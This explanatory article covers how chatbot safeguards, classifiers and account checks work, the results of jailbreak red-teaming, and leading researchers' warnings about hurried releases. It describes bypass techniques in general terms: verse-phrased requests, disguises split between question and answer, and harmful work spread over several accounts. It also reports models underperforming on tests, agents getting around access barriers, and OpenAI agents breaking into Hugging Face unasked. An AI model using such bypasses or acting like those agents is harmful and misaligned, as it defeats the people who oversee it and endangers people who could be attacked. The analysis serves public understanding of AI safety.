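# Rapid public release of AI models and the failure of their safety guardrails

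## How the safeguards on public chatbots work

A public chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini is a large language model with a website or an app in front of it. The model is a program that has picked up patterns from an enormous amount of text, including text on chemistry, virology and computer security. In its raw form, such a model can describe how to make dangerous substances from household items, according to *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, an article in The Spokesman-Review republished from The New York Times. Companies therefore add safeguards before they release a model to stop it from giving dangerous help or taking forbidden actions. The press mostly calls these safeguards guardrails. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past them.

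In December 2025, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates and advises on behalf of Congress, published a *Science & Tech Spotlight* stating that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse, even with safeguards. It also cites a broader finding by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body, that nobody can fully secure any AI system. In one of its examples, researchers claimed to have bypassed a new system's safeguards a day after its release. The document is a short overview, not an audit, but AI companies concede its main point. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* grants that no system on the market has perfectly robust defences. Saying that no system is immune is still a weak claim, because security depends on how much work a bypass takes and how much the person gains by it, and the evidence on those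 questions is much less settled.

### From a request to an answer

When someone types a question, the company knows which account sent it. A safety classifier, a separate and smaller AI system, reads the question and may block it. Otherwise, the question reaches the model, which may decline to answer. If the model starts to answer, a classifier checks the answer as it appears and can cut it off. The company usually keeps a record, and software or staff may later review it and close the account.

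The model declines because of refusal training. Developers show it thousands of requests that it should not answer and reward it for refusing, hoping that it will recognise other forbidden requests too. Most developers also write attacks and train the model to resist them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this practice almost ubiquitous among the most advanced models. Refusal training usually leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model and teaches it when to withhold that knowledge, but the model may not refuse a familiar request written in an unfamiliar style. Researchers in Italy got past the safeguards of 31 AI systems by putting their requests into verse, The Spokesman-Review reports.

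Some requests are ambiguous. For example, someone defending a computer network may need the same information as someone attacking it, and may ask for it in the same words. Companies sometimes leave a known loophole open because closing it would also block the defenders.

Refusal training has improved a lot. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how the company's current flagship model and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, handled a fixed set of jailbreak prompts with the classifiers switched off, so that only the models' own refusals counted. Sol refused 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts and Astra refused 97.3%. On the cybersecurity prompts, the refusal rate rose from 59.0% to 91.5%, so about one in twelve still got past Astra's refusals. OpenAI had attacker models write the prompts specifically to beat its earlier models, so Sol's low scores are partly a result of the test's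 design and are a poor guide to ordinary use. But half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which makes the gain more convincing.

Classifiers are meant to catch what refusal training misses. Anthropic trains its own on examples it generates from a written list of rules (help with college chemistry homework is fine, help with making chemical weapons is not). By Anthropic's account, the first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised computing costs by 23.7% and led Claude to refuse slightly more harmless questions. Every classifier involves this tradeoff. A company can add a safety margin by setting the threshold to block more than is strictly necessary, but legitimate users will then have more harmless requests refused.

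That first generation used one classifier for the question and another for the answer, so an attacker could disguise each half until neither looked dangerous alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's repair, a classifier that reads the answer together with the question that prompted it. To limit the extra computation, a much lighter test runs first, using numbers the model already computes as it writes, and sends only suspicious exchanges to the full classifier. The new system wrongly refuses about 0.05% of harmless queries and adds roughly 1% to the computation required. OpenAI uses a broadly similar arrangement, in which a fast classifier picks out conversations that touch on biology, chemistry or hacking, and a slower one decides whether to block the response.

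Account checks let OpenAI respond to a suspicious user by monitoring the account more closely, limiting it to a more restrictive version of the model or, in worse cases, banning it. OpenAI also reserves some abilities for users it has vetted, a practice known as restricted release. It calls enforcement against accounts "a coarse tool". Users can try to open new accounts after a ban, or spread a harmful project over several accounts and sessions so that each step looks permissible. Many people also use the model through another company's app. OpenAI lets these companies attach an identifier to each end user; without one, it may have to either penalize the whole app or take no action.

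The last safeguard is log review, which often happens too late to stop the misuse. Anthropic used this kind of monitoring to detect a team of Chinese state-sponsored hackers who had used Claude to try to break into roughly 30 companies and government agencies. The earlier safeguards had failed to stop them. Experts quoted by The Spokesman-Review say monitoring remains difficult because companies must watch a huge volume of activity across the world and are wary of barring legitimate customers.

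These safeguards depend on the model running on the company's own computers. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters, which are the numbers that determine its output. They can then run the model without the developer's classifiers, account checks and logs, and can also train it to stop refusing requests.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak uses a single technique to unlock a whole class of forbidden behaviours, so a person who has it can keep getting answers. The distinction matters most for weapons. OpenAI worries less about a single bad answer in biology because it hypothesizes that someone building a weapon would need repeated, tailored help over many steps.

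Companies look for jailbreaks through red-teaming, which means authorised attempts to break a system's safeguards. In Anthropic's exercise, Cunningham and colleagues gave participants eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and asked for one strategy that would draw detailed answers to all of them. An answer counted as a success if it met at least half as many points on a grading list as an unguarded model's answer. They classed an attack that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions as a high-risk vulnerability.

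The red team found 13 such vulnerabilities in the older classifiers over 695,000 queries. Four of them worked on all eight questions, and participants reported spending an average of 27 hours to find each of those four. Participants spent more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which did not work on all eight questions. The change is encouraging, but one discovery is too few to reliably estimate how often such vulnerabilities can be found.

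Two details in the paper qualify its headline result that no red-teamer found a universal jailbreak. First, a footnote defines a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the target questions, while the headline result requires all eight. An attack that reliably worked on six would arguably meet the footnote's definition but not the headline's. Second, the result depends a good deal on who does the testing. An intermediate version of the system also survived the paid contest, but expert red-teamers working outside the contest then found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

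Jailbreaks also tend to reduce the model's performance. Cunningham and colleagues ran two attacks on Claude Opus 4 while it answered a set of difficult science questions, and its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. A person who gets past the safeguards may therefore end up with a less capable assistant than the one the company sells. But the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a third that reduces accuracy less.

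### Why repeated attempts matter

No single safeguard stops every attack, so developers use several together, and an attacker must get past all of them. They call this defence in depth. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) compares the safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, where the solid part of one slice covers the holes in the next.

Take an illustrative case, with numbers that describe no real product. A classifier blocks 99% of attempts, and the attempts are independent of one another, like throws of a die. The chance that a hundred attempts in a row all fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times, or about 0.37. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore

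1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

Suppose the company closes any account after five blocked attempts. A person with one account then gets five tries, and the chance of a success drops to 1 − 0.99^5, or about 4.9%, even though the classifier is no better. Someone with twenty accounts gets a hundred tries and is back to 63%, so the ban's value depends on how hard it is to open new accounts. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) treat bans this way in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. In their proposed test, the developer tells the red team when they would have lost an account, instead of actually banning them, and adds the time it would take to get around the ban to their score.

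Adding a second layer has a larger effect. If the first layer stops 99% of attempts and the second stops 99% of those that get past it, one attempt in 10,000 gets through both, and the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is only about 1%. If the second layer misses mostly the same kinds of attempts as the first and stops only half of those that reach it, that chance is 39%.

| Illustrative arrangement | Chance per attempt | Attempts | Chance that at least one passes |
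| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One classifier | 1% | 100 | 63% |
| One classifier, ban after five blocks, one account | 1% | 5 | 4.9% |
| The same, twenty accounts | 1% | 100 | 63% |
| Two layers with unrelated blind spots | 0.01% | 100 | 1.0% |
| Two layers, the second stopping half of what the first misses | 0.5% | 100 | 39% |

The protection depends heavily on the layers failing independently, and there is reason to doubt that they do. A disguise that hides the purpose of a request from the model may well hide it from a classifier too, particularly when one company trained both on similar material. OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". An Anthropic spokesperson told the New York Times that bypassing one layer does not bypass the others. That is a fair description of the system's design, but only testing can show whether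 a given attack beats one layer or several.

The assumption that attempts are independent is also doubtful, and it can make the estimated risk too high or too low. Suppose one person in a hundred has a phrasing that always works and the other ninety-nine have none that ever will. The classifier still blocks 99% of attempts, but even if everyone tries a hundred times, only 1% of people succeed. However, attackers learn from refusals, so a later try may have better odds than an early one, and a jailbreak that has worked once will often work again, including for other people. Clymer and colleagues point out that many more people look for weaknesses once a model is public, and that people who don't want to harm anyone may find jailbreaks and share them with people who do.

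Most measurements of repeated attempts concern prompt injection, in which an attacker crafts input that makes a model follow the attacker's instructions. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers who had ten tries succeeded about half the time against major models released up to July 2025. (If those tries were independent, each would have had a chance of roughly 7%.) More recent models do better. On a set of attacks from the security firm Gray Swan, OpenAI reports an estimated chance of at least one success in fifteen attempts of 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra. These rates don't directly measure how models handle weapons questions, where the Anthropic exercise produced one broad jailbreak in 198,000 tries. A single unwanted action is far easier to get than dependable help with a whole forbidden subject, so a success rate in a news report is hard to interpret without knowing which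 of the two it measures.

### What a successful jailbreak is worth

Uplift is how much more a person can do with the AI system than with the tools they already had. If a jailbroken chatbot only repeats what a library book contains, the safeguards have failed and the world is not much more dangerous. Clymer and colleagues turn the idea into a subtraction:

uplift = risk with the safeguarded assistant − risk with no assistant.

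One way to calculate each risk is to multiply the number of people who try to cause a particular kind of harm in a year by their average chance of success and the expected damage from a success. The chance of success grows with the time a person puts in, and safeguards help by using up some of that time. For example, if someone will spend three weeks on a project and needs two of them to get past the safeguards, their chance of success is the same as after one week with an unguarded model. If a universal jailbreak appears online and cuts those two weeks to an afternoon, most of the protection is lost.

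Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and it suits slow projects better than fast ones. If a few answers can do serious damage, a company has no time to notice the jailbreak and fix the vulnerability. Their method would also miss any harm that nobody thought to include in the test questions.

### When nobody asked for the forbidden action

The failures described so far involve a person who wants something the company forbids. An agent, however, can do what its instructions forbid even while working on an innocent task. Agents are AI systems that take actions with tools, such as running code or using the internet. "The guardrails failed" could describe either kind of failure, but the two have different causes and remedies. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) distinguishes the pathway in which malicious actors use the model from the one in which the model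 itself takes unauthorised actions.

A classifier that looks for dangerous requests is little use in the second case, because the request was harmless. Developers instead train the model to respect limits, isolate the computers it works on, and monitor what it does. In one of OpenAI's tests, an agent was supposed to stop when it met a barrier, such as an error message denying it access. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The situations were mostly low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off outside controls that might have stopped many of the attempts. For public use, the company has added a monitor that reads the model's working notes and actions and can halt the task. The monitor runs alongside the agent and does not approve each step beforehand, so OpenAI warns that harmful actions can occur before it intervenes.

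In prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in a web page or document, and an agent that reads them breaks its limits even though its user did nothing wrong. This has features of both kinds of failure, but it belongs with the first because somebody set out to defeat the safeguards.

### Why one company's failure concerns other countries

The leading companies sell the same model in most countries, so a jailbreak found in one country will generally work in the others. The people harmed may live in a different country from the person who uses it. A pathogen made in one country can spread to others, and the hackers Anthropic caught had picked targets around the world. The worst cases OpenAI plans for in cybersecurity include self-spreading attack code against widely used software and a major intrusion into the international financial system, both of which would affect more than one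 country.

Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards on new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models might help someone create a biological weapon. A government may have no say in how strong those safeguards are, even if its citizens would be among the victims of an attack. One advantage of central control is that when a company fixes a flaw in the safeguards of a model it hosts, it can fix it for every country at once. It can't do this with an open-weight model, because other people already have copies on their own machines.

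## What leading AI researchers have warned of

The danger to other countries is one part of a larger warning that leading AI researchers gave during 2026, in several texts and to several audiences. Put together, it comes to four claims:

1. Public models are reaching abilities that matter for weapons and cyberattacks.
2. People can get past the safeguards on these models.
3. Companies release models faster than anyone can properly test the safeguards.
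4. When safeguards fail in one place, people in other countries can suffer the harm.

The four claims depend on each other. A jailbreak matters little if the model has no dangerous information to reveal, and a slower release schedule helps only if the extra testing finds flaws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents evidence on all four claims but makes no specific policy recommendations. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the work, and more than 100 experts contributed. The report relies on research published before December 2025, so it does not cover the incidents of summer 2026.

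Since that summer, much of the public alarm has instead been about companies using AI to build better AI, which would continue even if every company stopped releasing chatbots. The two warnings overlap, because faster research produces more capable models to release and leaves less time to test them, but evidence for one is often weak evidence for the other.

Researchers have given similar warnings before. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Bengio signed it. That May, he signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as did the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei. The companies did not pause.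 In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to act coherently in the world or deceive anyone, and researchers would have learned little from studying them for longer.

### Abilities that matter for weapons and cyberattacks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which OpenAI's 2025 model o3 outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. In a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws the organisers planted in real software. Underground markets sell ready-made AI tools that reduce the skill an attacker needs, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

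These results show skill only at particular tasks. To make a weapon, a person with good written advice would still have to buy equipment, obtain regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures, and some experts think those barriers remain high for novices. The most useful evidence would come from trials that give one group a model and another group only the internet, then compare what each achieves. Such trials are hard to run because researchers who study real weapons risk breaking national security laws or international treaties, so they generally use harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. If novices with a current model did no better at these tasks than novices with a search engine, the claim would be much weaker for biology.

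The evidence on cyberattacks has changed faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI had mostly sped up existing methods, and that nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a real attack from start to finish. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. This is strong evidence of what AI agents can do, but weaker evidence of what a member of the public can get from a chatbot, because OpenAI was running a test with safeguards switched off.

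Defenders can use the same ability to find and fix flaws, and the 2026 report leaves open which side gains more. If software makers repaired flaws faster than attackers could exploit them, more capable models might make computer networks safer on balance, but biology has no obvious equivalent of a software update.

### Safeguards that people can bypass

The literal claim that people can bypass safeguards is the best supported of the four, because the companies themselves concede it. The 2026 report also gives a reason to expect the problem to last. Developers cannot write down everything they want from a model as a training objective, and they can't trace exactly why it gives a particular answer. Computer scientists cannot yet show that a language model meets a numerical reliability target, as engineers in older safety-critical industries often must for their systems.

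The British government tests successive models to try to measure how much effort it takes to bypass their safeguards. If that effort kept growing faster than the models' dangerous abilities, bypasses would still be possible but would matter much less. Amodei takes roughly this position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that whether someone can misuse a model to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers choose and how they test them, and that the right choices can make the risk very small.

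Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic who wants much stronger measures, calls Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for the systems it is trying to build in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). But he agrees with Dario Amodei that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. The two disagree mainly about whether careful engineering will still be enough when models are much more capable, which current jailbreak statistics can't settle.

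### Releases that outpace testing

Testing has become harder as models have improved. According to the 2026 report, models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. In experiments, some have performed below their real ability. A company can therefore run every test it planned and still miss a dangerous ability. Competition makes this worse, because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival.

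Outside testers also depend on the company's permission. Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, or to any other safety agency outside the United States for checks before release. The institute told British MPs this, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο βασιλιάς Κάρολος σε ρόλο διαμεσολαβητή*. Others may have tested the model, but governments abroad had to rely on someone else's tests.

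Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in Washington that companies' published evaluations may not represent the settings in which they actually use their models (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). His remarks were mainly about models running inside companies.

A flaw that testers find after release supports the claim that releases come too fast only if the company could probably have found it with a few more weeks and the methods it already had. Some jailbreaks surface only once the public starts looking, and more private testing would probably miss them. A short delay does little to prevent these, but quick repairs after release may help a lot.

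Amodei now thinks that companies could use extra time well. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists what he would spend it on: better day-to-day operations, testing, alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend) and interpretability (working out what happens inside it). He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. His proposal would slow the growth of capabilities without stopping training.

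Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, endorsed Amodei's call but suggested a narrower step. He thinks research is unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back new abilities from public release, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would address the complaint about hurried releases but do very little about the dangers of research inside companies.

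Governments have trouble keeping up with AI. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei points out that models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in four years. A major law can take about as long to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

### Harm in other countries

Economists would call the cross-border problem an externality. A company earns the income from releasing a model, while strangers, many of them abroad, suffer part of the harm if someone misuses it, so the company has too little reason to spend money on preventing that harm, even if its managers mean well. The 2026 report adds that hospitals, banks and schools around the world use applications built on a handful of models, mostly from the United States and China, so one flaw can appear in many places at once.

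Cyberattacks with foreign victims are direct evidence for the claim that a failed safeguard in one country can harm people in others, and such attacks are not hard to find. For biological weapons, the claim rests on reasoning about how disease spreads. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to people one at a time. Good local defences would weaken the claim, because a country that patches its software quickly and detects outbreaks early is less exposed to someone else's failed safeguard.

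Governments can accept these warnings and still refuse to slow down. Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council in September 2026, and Amodei's plan calls for eventual coordination with authoritarian states, but neither the United States nor China welcomed a slowdown. According to Alberto Romero in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* described Amodei's call as an attempt to hold back Chinese development. The two governments did agree to a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei has welcomed.

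### The separate warning about research inside companies

The paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues appeared on 28 September 2026. Its authors include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They warn of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, compressing years of progress into months or less. Public chatbots play almost no part in this process.

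The central question is whether extra research effort runs into diminishing returns. Let A stand for how much research a fixed stock of computer chips can do with current software, and S for all the research effort spent so far. In a simple version of the model,

A = S^r,

where r is the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, the effort added each month is proportional to A. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to S^(r − 1). If r is below 1, growth slows down as effort accumulates; if r is exactly 1, it stays constant; above 1, it keeps accelerating.

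Chan and colleagues use earlier estimates of r for three subfields of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

AI researchers need chips to run experiments. The limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if those experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest models grow, but nobody knows yet whether they do. Training a leading model can also take three months or more, and some research tasks may be hard to automate. The paper describes its evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed, and says that productivity gains have not yet reached the level an explosion would require.

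Their most relevant point for public release is that if models capable of helping with biological weapons arrive before adequate safeguards against misuse, faster research makes that gap more dangerous. Amodei worries as much about agents acting on their own. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a group of agents like those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers). The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, so this is a forecast about stronger systems. It can be checked between March and September 2027.

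*“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* (Dong, 2026) relays a 3 October post in which Hinton wrote that the idea of an intelligence explosion is old, but that many researchers at the frontier have only recently come to believe it could happen soon. Their change of mind deserves some weight because they are close to the work, but it isn't independent evidence if they are all responding to the same few company figures. Anthropic is the source of one of the paper's most striking numbers, a rise from 1% to 26% between March and August in the share of research work that AI completed with only high-level supervision.

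### Warnings from people who sell the models

Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Anthropic has confidentially filed a draft of the documents it needs to sell shares, and that xAI has raised $20 billion to expand. A chief executive who calls his product dangerously powerful is also advertising it. The Korea Times' *King Charles warns AI leaders of 'existential dangers'* (2026) describes other suspicions about the executives, including that they want rules that would preserve their lead, or an excuse to slow their own spending.

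These motives are plausible and are a good reason to discount claims that only a company can verify, but they do not show that the claims are false. Hinton and Bengio, who work at universities and sell no chatbots, make much the same argument. The company scientists on the September paper signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), so their signatures do not bind their employers.

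A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its sincerity than an essay. Amodei's first step was to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with the kind of access employees have, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. By November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. Amodei also writes that the company has repeatedly given up revenue for its mission. Mowshowitz is less flattering, and thinks Anthropic does the right thing against its own interests only some of the time.

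### Doubts about capability

Yann LeCun, often named with Hinton and Bengio as a founder of modern AI, did not co-write the September paper. He has long argued that because language models learn mainly by predicting text, they lack a real understanding of the physical world and cannot plan reliably. He thinks making them larger will not produce human-level intelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus focuses more on unreliability, arguing that models sound fluent but make elementary mistakes when a problem differs from what they have seen before.

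Chan and colleagues accept some of this. They note that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days, and that models with good benchmark scores do not always make people more productive. Unreliability is a serious obstacle to a long attack. If an attack needs 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes all 20 in about 36% of attempts (0.95^20). But if the agent notices each error and gets a second try with the same odds, the figure rises to about 95%. The success of a long attack therefore depends heavily on whether the agent can recover from mistakes. The 2026 report listed this among agents' weaknesses, but the Hugging Face attack suggests they have become better at it.

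If LeCun is right, today's kind of model is much less likely to drive an intelligence explosion. That would weaken the argument about public release less, because a model can find flaws in software without understanding the physical world, and one that makes odd mistakes may also make them when deciding what to refuse. People who doubt how intelligent these systems are can still want tighter control of them, as Marcus did when he signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

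### Doubts about a slowdown

When King Charles III hosted AI executives at Dumfries House in Scotland in September, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said each company should decide when its own products are ready. The Korea Times' *The king and AI* (2026) reports his view that a company should hold back an unsafe product and keep working on it. "You should go as fast as you can, but no faster than that," he told broadcasters. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has also questioned the need for an industry-wide slowdown.

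Huang also said that companies must become much more rigorous before they release anything, so his position is more demanding than it may seem. Companies do sometimes hold back. OpenAI, for example, paused training twice in three months. But the second pause followed another escape by its agents, and a rule that depends on a company's own judgement works best when the company notices the problem in time. The externality is also a problem, because a company can sincerely judge a product ready while giving too little weight to harm to people who aren't its customers. Nvidia sells the chips, so it has its own commercial reason to prefer speed.

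*We will not lose control of our destiny* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Scottish meeting produced no commitments. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said there that artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most mental work, was a few years away. On 4 December, representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic met again, this time at Buckingham Palace, where the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published ten principles drawn from the first meeting. According to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), the principles require AI to be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and hold that humans must always stay in control of it. Huang and Amodei could both agree to that wording because it doesn't specify how much testing a model needs or who may stop a release.

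Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, had told a parliamentary committee a few days earlier that AI had reached a "tipping point". He wants world leaders to ratify a global agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. Such an agreement could set the tests and powers that the principles leave out, but the United States and China would need to sign it.

### Whether a model can be safe by itself

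Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have argued since 2024 that the whole debate wrongly treats safety as a property of a model. Whether an answer does harm depends on who asked for it and what they do with it, and the model usually has no information about either. The same polite email asking someone to open an attachment may be office routine or the start of a fraud. More training won't help the model tell the two apart, because the request doesn't contain the information needed to do so.

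They therefore think most defences belong at the point where an attack reaches its target. Email providers can filter fraud, and software makers can fix flaws whether a person or a machine found them. They also think researchers should measure uplift, which is how much a model adds to what an attacker could already do. On this view, a successful jailbreak in a laboratory is weak evidence of danger in the world.

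The argument is convincing for fraud and for much of computer security. It is weaker for detailed help with mass-casualty weapons, where few people have a legitimate need and a company can vet them individually. Companies that check accounts and review logs also supply some of the context that the model lacks. Some defences at the point of attack are slow. A country may need months to vaccinate its population, so a safeguard that only delays an attacker can still be worth having.

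Narayanan was a senior adviser to the 2026 report, and Kapoor was in its writing group. The report has chapters on safeguards and one on helping societies absorb the harm when safeguards fail. The disagreement is therefore partly about how to divide money and attention between preventing harm and absorbing it.

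## UK government tests of successive models' safeguards

How much to spend on preventing misuse depends partly on whether safeguards are getting harder to break. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested advanced models since November 2023, and its staff have tried to break the safeguards of most leading AI companies. The institute also measures how well models can hack and whether AI agents stay within their limits.

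In April 2024, AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, tested public chatbots and found their safeguards vulnerable to even basic jailbreaks. Some models gave harmful answers even without a dedicated attempt to get past their safeguards, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The institute identified the five models it tested only by colour, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*, so the results describe the industry in early 2024 but can't show which companies have improved since.

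### How AISI runs a test

AISI's testers usually work with the company and act as attackers. They start with requests that the company's policy forbids, such as questions about biological weapons, and look for a universal jailbreak. An attack that is already public may be enough, but otherwise they have to develop a new one. They then report their findings, the company tries to fix the problems, and the process may repeat several times.

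"Time to jailbreak" is the number of hours of expert work it takes to find an attack that succeeds on a high proportion of the requests. Only the first attacker has to do all this work, because others can copy the attack. The hours are for professional specialists, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at AISI, Xander Davies calls the measure "pretty rough" and says the team is working on better ones.

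### The 40-fold increase

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers models up to October of that year. By then the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. Its jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards, although Cunningham and colleagues had found that jailbreaks can make a model much less accurate.

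The encouraging result comes from two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to break one system's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, to break the other's.

The two times measure different kinds of work. The expert broke the first system with a published attack, so the ten minutes were spent finding and applying it, while the second system required a new attack. Without the published attack, the first system might also have taken hours to break, and the ratio would be much smaller. Resisting published attacks is still an improvement, because most people who want to misuse a chatbot probably can't invent their own.

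AISI also gives only one time for each system, and luck plays a part in any search. Suppose that an expert is equally likely to find a working attack in any minute of the search. If two systems are equally hard to break, the chance that the second takes at least k times as long as the first is

1 / (1 + k).

For seven hours against ten minutes, k is 42 and the chance is 1/43, or about 2.3%. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but the size of the improvement is much less certain. Making a system ten times as hard to break in six months would still be a good result, and it would produce a gap this large about 19% of the time. AISI also picked this pair as an example after studying more than 30 systems, which makes an unusually large gap more likely.

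### Topic, developer and access

Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended subjects. Davies describes a model that his team broke in about five hours on biology and about ten minutes on other kinds of harmful request. Companies often build a classifier for one subject only, which leaves the others with less protection. Biological weapons are probably easier to guard against than hacking, because a subject with few innocent uses is easier to restrict without refusing ordinary customers. Even within one subject, AISI found that some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

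These differences help explain why the news about jailbreaks is contradictory. A company can truthfully report strong safeguards in biology while people on social media post shocking answers on other subjects from the same model.

Safeguards also vary in strength between developers. Davies says his team could break the safeguards on one company's latest model in about 30 minutes, while another company's took about five hours. AISI attributes most of this variation to how much effort companies put into building and testing their defences, and to which products they choose to protect best.

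In a public attack competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan, models' scores on a difficult science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). This gives little support to some people's expectation that the problem would shrink as models became more intelligent, because a smart enough model would recognise manipulation. AISI points out that a more capable model can even be easier to attack if it can interpret a disguised request that a weaker classifier cannot.

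AISI's experts break open-weight models about as quickly as a poorly defended commercial one, because the safeguards are easy to remove. Results also depend on how much access the tester has. A tester with inside access may see which classifier blocked an answer and why, and can then correct the attack in fewer tries. An ordinary customer may see only that the answer has stopped, so an equally skilled outsider would probably need more hours to find the same attack.

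### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

AISI's experts spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). It worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had given them, including long tasks in which the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the version it supplied for retesting had a configuration problem, so AISI could not check whether the final changes worked. Other outside experts tested the final version separately, and it blocked every serious cybersecurity jailbreak that they had found and OpenAI had verified.

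The next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went through several rounds of testing before OpenAI released it in July. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Some of them let the model complete long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing exploits for them. They also appeared not to reduce its hacking performance on public benchmarks.

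OpenAI most wants to prevent jailbreaks that keep working throughout a task, as AISI's did. Its reason is much the same as in biology, since serious hacking takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model.

OpenAI replies that AISI had help that real attackers lack. The testers could read the reasoning of the AI system that decides whether to block an answer, knew the exact wording of the company's policy, and saw the classifiers' verdicts in real time. OpenAI argues that giving trusted testers this much access helps it find and fix weaknesses. By launch, it had worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks AISI reported.

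Because of this access, "within hours" is not a reliable estimate of how long an outsider would need. But the access affects how quickly someone finds a jailbreak more than whether one exists, and an attack developed with inside help may work just as well for people without it. There are also more outsiders than testers, and they have no launch date to meet. AISI expects further testing to reveal similar jailbreaks.

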